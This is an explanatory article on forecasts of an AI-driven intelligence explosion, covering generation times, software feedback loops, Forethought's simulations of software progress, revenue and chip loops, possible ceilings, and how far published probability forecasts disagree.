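| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 18 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | 24 | 11.25 |
| 5 | 64 | 4.3 billion | 30 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 2,048 | A number with 309 digits | 60 | 11.99 |

If every generation takes six months, only ten fit into five years, so ability stays finite over that period even if each generation squares it. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 12 months, and ability goes to infinity even if each generation adds just one unit.

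Large gains per generation can't make up for generation times that fall too slowly. Suppose the first generation takes six months, the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on. The thousandth generation then arrives after about 45 months and the millionth after about 86, but there is no date by which every generation will have arrived.

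If each six-month generation squares ability, growth is faster than any exponential and the doubling time shrinks toward zero. Ability still never reaches infinity, so this isn't an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. In equations without delays, this kind of growth requires a very particular formula, but Ord considers it the default form of accelerating growth once generations take time. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore much easier to achieve than a strict explosion, although the two always coincide in the Jones equation with constant exponents.

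In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI researchers run on the chips they help to improve. Each doubling of chip speed would make them think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. But real chips also need factories and growing amounts of labour and capital, which don't speed up just because the researchers do.

### What sets the generation time

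The generation time depends on what AI is improving. Ord gives a range from seconds for the instructions and tools around a model, to months for better pre-training, to decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own tools will probably run out of useful changes unless the underlying model also improves, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its model fixed.

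A new model takes months to develop because the company has to run experiments, train the model and test it before relying on it. More efficient algorithms can shorten the training run, but any gain used for that can't also make the model more capable. Ten doublings of training efficiency could cut a three-month run to about two hours, but the resulting model would be no more capable than the old one. If the company used the whole gain to make the model more capable instead, the run would still take three months.

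Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, ability cannot become infinite in finite time, but it could still grow extremely fast. For example, if each generation doubled ability, and the generation time fell to a month and a half and stayed there, ability would grow 256-fold a year.

On the path Ord finds plausible, progress is exponential at first, at the pace human researchers can manage. It accelerates while AI shortens the generation time, then becomes exponential again at a much higher rate once that time stops falling. Finally, it levels off as ability approaches a ceiling. The acceleration is temporary, but AI research could remain faster until it nears the ceiling. Nobody outside the AI companies knows their generation times well, and Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report them.

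### How much progress might fit into a year?

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly software progress would speed up after full automation if *r* kept its historical value and nothing else held progress back. They start from an estimate that training efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. With the average of Ho and Whitfill's exponents, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, software would be improving ten times as fast as today.

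Progress reaches the tenfold pace only at the end of the 17 months. The nine doublings in the calculation would take about 40 months at today's pace, so the average speed-up is only about 2.4 times. The ninth doubling takes two weeks, far less than a three-month training run, so the tenfold figure comes from the part of the curve where generation times would matter most. Two months later the equation reaches infinity, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer applies at that point.

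The calculation also relies on an exponent of 1.4 on research labour, which is hard to defend for copies of one model. If the exponent were 0.5 and *r* stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 44 months. Efficiency would have to improve about 15-million-fold in that time, compared with about 370-fold in the original calculation, and that much improvement may not be possible.

Chan and colleagues' calculation is cautious in one respect. Its first doubling takes as long as a doubling does now, with only thousands of human researchers. Yet they estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers, if expert-level systems cost as much to run as today's.

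In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden include an immediate jump. They assume that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Its computing stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to understand it or make it safer. Their simulations draw three main numbers from wide ranges:

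- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- The return to research, adjusted for the fixed supply of experiment compute, lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Efficiency can improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) before it reaches a ceiling.

The results are expressed in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that rate to software and half to growing compute, so with compute fixed, three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

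| Amount of AI progress | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Even three years of AI progress in one year would be dramatic, since roughly three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden don't expect thirty years of progress in one year unless AI finds a radically new approach.

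The one-year results depend mostly on the initial jump. If software progress stayed at its new speed, a sixfold jump would be enough to fit three years of progress into one, and a twentyfold jump would be enough to fit ten. The simulations spread the jump evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the chances of jumps at least that large are about 60 and 17 percent, which almost exactly match the results in the table. Cases in which the feedback loop speeds up progress further roughly offset cases in which progress slows.

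There is little evidence about the size of the jump. In one survey that Davidson and Houlden use, five researchers estimated how many times faster overall progress would be with this much AI labour. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5, but the mean rose to 14 when they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up. If labour and experiments are complements, the jump could be much smaller. With the harmonic mean used earlier, 900 times the labour would not quite double research effort. Software progress would then be at most twice as fast, which would only make up for the lack of growth in compute.

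### What would end a spurt

Even if progress began to accelerate, it would eventually reach a limit. The most familiar limit is the best performance possible with a given amount of computing and energy, but Ord lists several that progress might reach earlier. Neural networks might be far less efficient than some other design that AI never finds. Training data might lack knowledge that people rarely write down. The first self-improving system might also have a weakness that it passes on to its successors. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels of performance.

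In Forethought's estimate of the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden think that the training efficiency of an AI able to automate research could improve about 10,000-fold before it matched that of human learning. The rest of their range comes largely from asking people how far software could surpass the brain. In a comment on the LessWrong version, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Forethought also cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

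Progress could stall long before any such ceiling because AI improves only parts of the training process. This is one reason Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts. A spurt could start with improvements that agents can verify in minutes and end when the remaining gains depend on large training runs.

Algorithmic efficiency could also keep accelerating while broader abilities, such as managing a project or judging a medical case, do not, because the feedback loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency adds 10 points to a score for these broader abilities, and each later doubling adds half as many points as the one before. The score would never rise by more than 20 points, however fast efficiency doubled.

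Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, whereas there may be too little data to train broader abilities. AI might solve old mathematical problems while messier fields progress slowly. But a system built to improve benchmark scores could also discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with broader abilities too.

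Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A car that never failed would drive infinitely many miles per failure, although its success rate would only have reached 100 percent. Ord makes the same point about time horizons. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, but the system could still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

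### Growth through chips and the economy

The calculations so far hold the number of chips fixed, but AI can also improve the supply. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat the software loop as the classic case of three feedback loops. AI already helps engineers design chips, and Chan and colleagues note that it could speed up robotics and so help automate chip production. The other two loops are slower because factories and data centres take years to build, but they can relieve shortages of computing that would stop software from improving on its own.

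Better software also leads to more chips and data, because revenue from better models pays for them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, economists' work on such loops goes back to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They derived conditions under which automation by AI would make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In 2026, Davidson and Houlden, with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, published a general method for combining many loops. It uses the same kind of matrix as Burtsev's, with inputs such as chips and data in place of companies. Because the matrix combines the loops, several that are each too weak alone can be strong enough together.

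Under a simplified condition from Cunningham and colleagues, progress can keep accelerating if the strengths of three feedback loops add up to more than 1, as long as revenue keeps paying for more chips. The first is the software loop, whose strength they estimated at 0.56. In the second, better models bring in revenue that pays for more training compute and data. In the third, revenue from better models pays for more of the computing used for research.

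Nobody has estimated the whole sum, but a rough calculation shows how strongly revenue would have to respond. It uses the same *r* of 1 and slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute as before, puts computing at 60 percent of research spending, and leaves out data. If each extra ECI point raises a company's budget by 1 percent, the second and third loops add about 0.10 to the sum. To supply the missing 0.44, each point would have to raise the budget by a little over 4 percent.

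Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. ECI has risen by 14 points a year, so revenue has grown by roughly 8 percent per point. If better models caused slightly more than half of this growth, the three loops together would reach the threshold. If the software loop is 0.1 to 0.2, as Naam estimates, better models would have to cause nearly all of the growth, or more than all of it.

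Revenue also grows because more people adopt existing AI, and nobody has separated the two causes. Much of the companies' spending depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. The calculation is therefore too rough to show that the threshold is close, but it shows that an estimate of the software loop alone can miss a large part of the feedback.

The loop through one company's revenue also can't run at this pace for long. If a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue tripled it every year, its revenue would exceed the annual output of the American economy, roughly $30 trillion, within six years. For revenue to keep growing that fast, AI would then have to make the economy grow much faster, and there is little sign of this so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity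 or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three.

Local opposition to data centres could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How far the forecasts disagree

Early measurements would give forecasters little warning. In the scenario of Chan and colleagues, software would be only about one ECI point ahead of steady growth after eight months, and five or six points ahead after a little over a year. But Epoch AI's range for a single model's score can span almost nine points. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) builds on the same scenario, with improvements arriving at random times, to study how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. Ord adds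 that high returns over a limited period can't confirm that an explosion will follow, because returns could change later.

The available forecasts also concern different events:

| Forecast | Made in | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute becomes three times as fast by 2029 (superforecasters) | August 2025 | 8% |
| The same (experts) | August 2025 | 20% |
| AI able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 (Jack Clark) | May 2026 | 60% |
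| Three years of progress in one, after full automation (Davidson and Houlden) | August 2025 | About 60% |

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The first three forecasts come from Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the evidence. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and his forecast does not cover how fast progress would be after that date.

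Anyone who accepted both Clark's forecast and Davidson and Houlden's would think a speed-up of this size far more likely than the superforecasters do. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 36 percent chance that AI can build its successor by the end of 2028 and that three years of progress later happen in one year. That is probably too high even on their own assumptions, because an AI could meet Clark's description without providing 900 times as much research labour. The two events may also be years apart.

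The superforecasters' 8 percent now looks too low, at least for the leading companies. METR found that Anthropic's ECI scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, three years ahead of the forecast's deadline and with people still directing the research. That figure is comparable with the forecast's threefold speed-up because ECI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute. But METR's figure is uncertain, and a threefold speed-up across the industry would require other companies to accelerate too.
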